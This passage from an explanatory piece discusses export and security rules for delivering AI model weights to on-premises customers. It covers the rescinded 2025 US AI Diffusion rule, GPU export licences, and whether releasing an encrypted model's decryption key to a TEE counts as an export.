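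The code exempts a model from these security measures if an openly downloadable model is at least as capable. This is reasonable, since there is little public benefit in guarding capabilities that anyone can already download. A model can therefore become exempt after it is deployed on a customer's premises, as better open models are released.

### US export rules

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with exceptions for companies based in allied countries. Companies had to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

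That announcement left American vendors without an enforced licence requirement aimed at weights. The department said a replacement would follow, so a vendor should check for one before each foreign delivery. Vendors still need a licence to export advanced GPUs to some countries and to do many kinds of business with sanctioned countries and companies. An on-site deployment abroad involves shipping a server full of these GPUs, so a vendor may need a licence for the hardware even when it doesn't need one for the model.

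If the US government again restricts the export of model weights, a broader export rule would matter. Under that rule, sending unclassified technology abroad doesn't count as an export if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption meets a recognised standard, and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Sending the decryption key requires the same permission as sending the technology itself if the sender knows that the key will release it.

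For the example model, the terabyte of encrypted weights might then cross a border freely, and the legal question would arise when the key broker released the 32-byte key. A vendor could argue that it releases nothing to a foreigner if only a TEE can read the decrypted weights. The government could answer that a customer with a probe can read them too. Until officials or a court settled the question, a careful vendor would get the licence before adding the customer's server to the broker's list.
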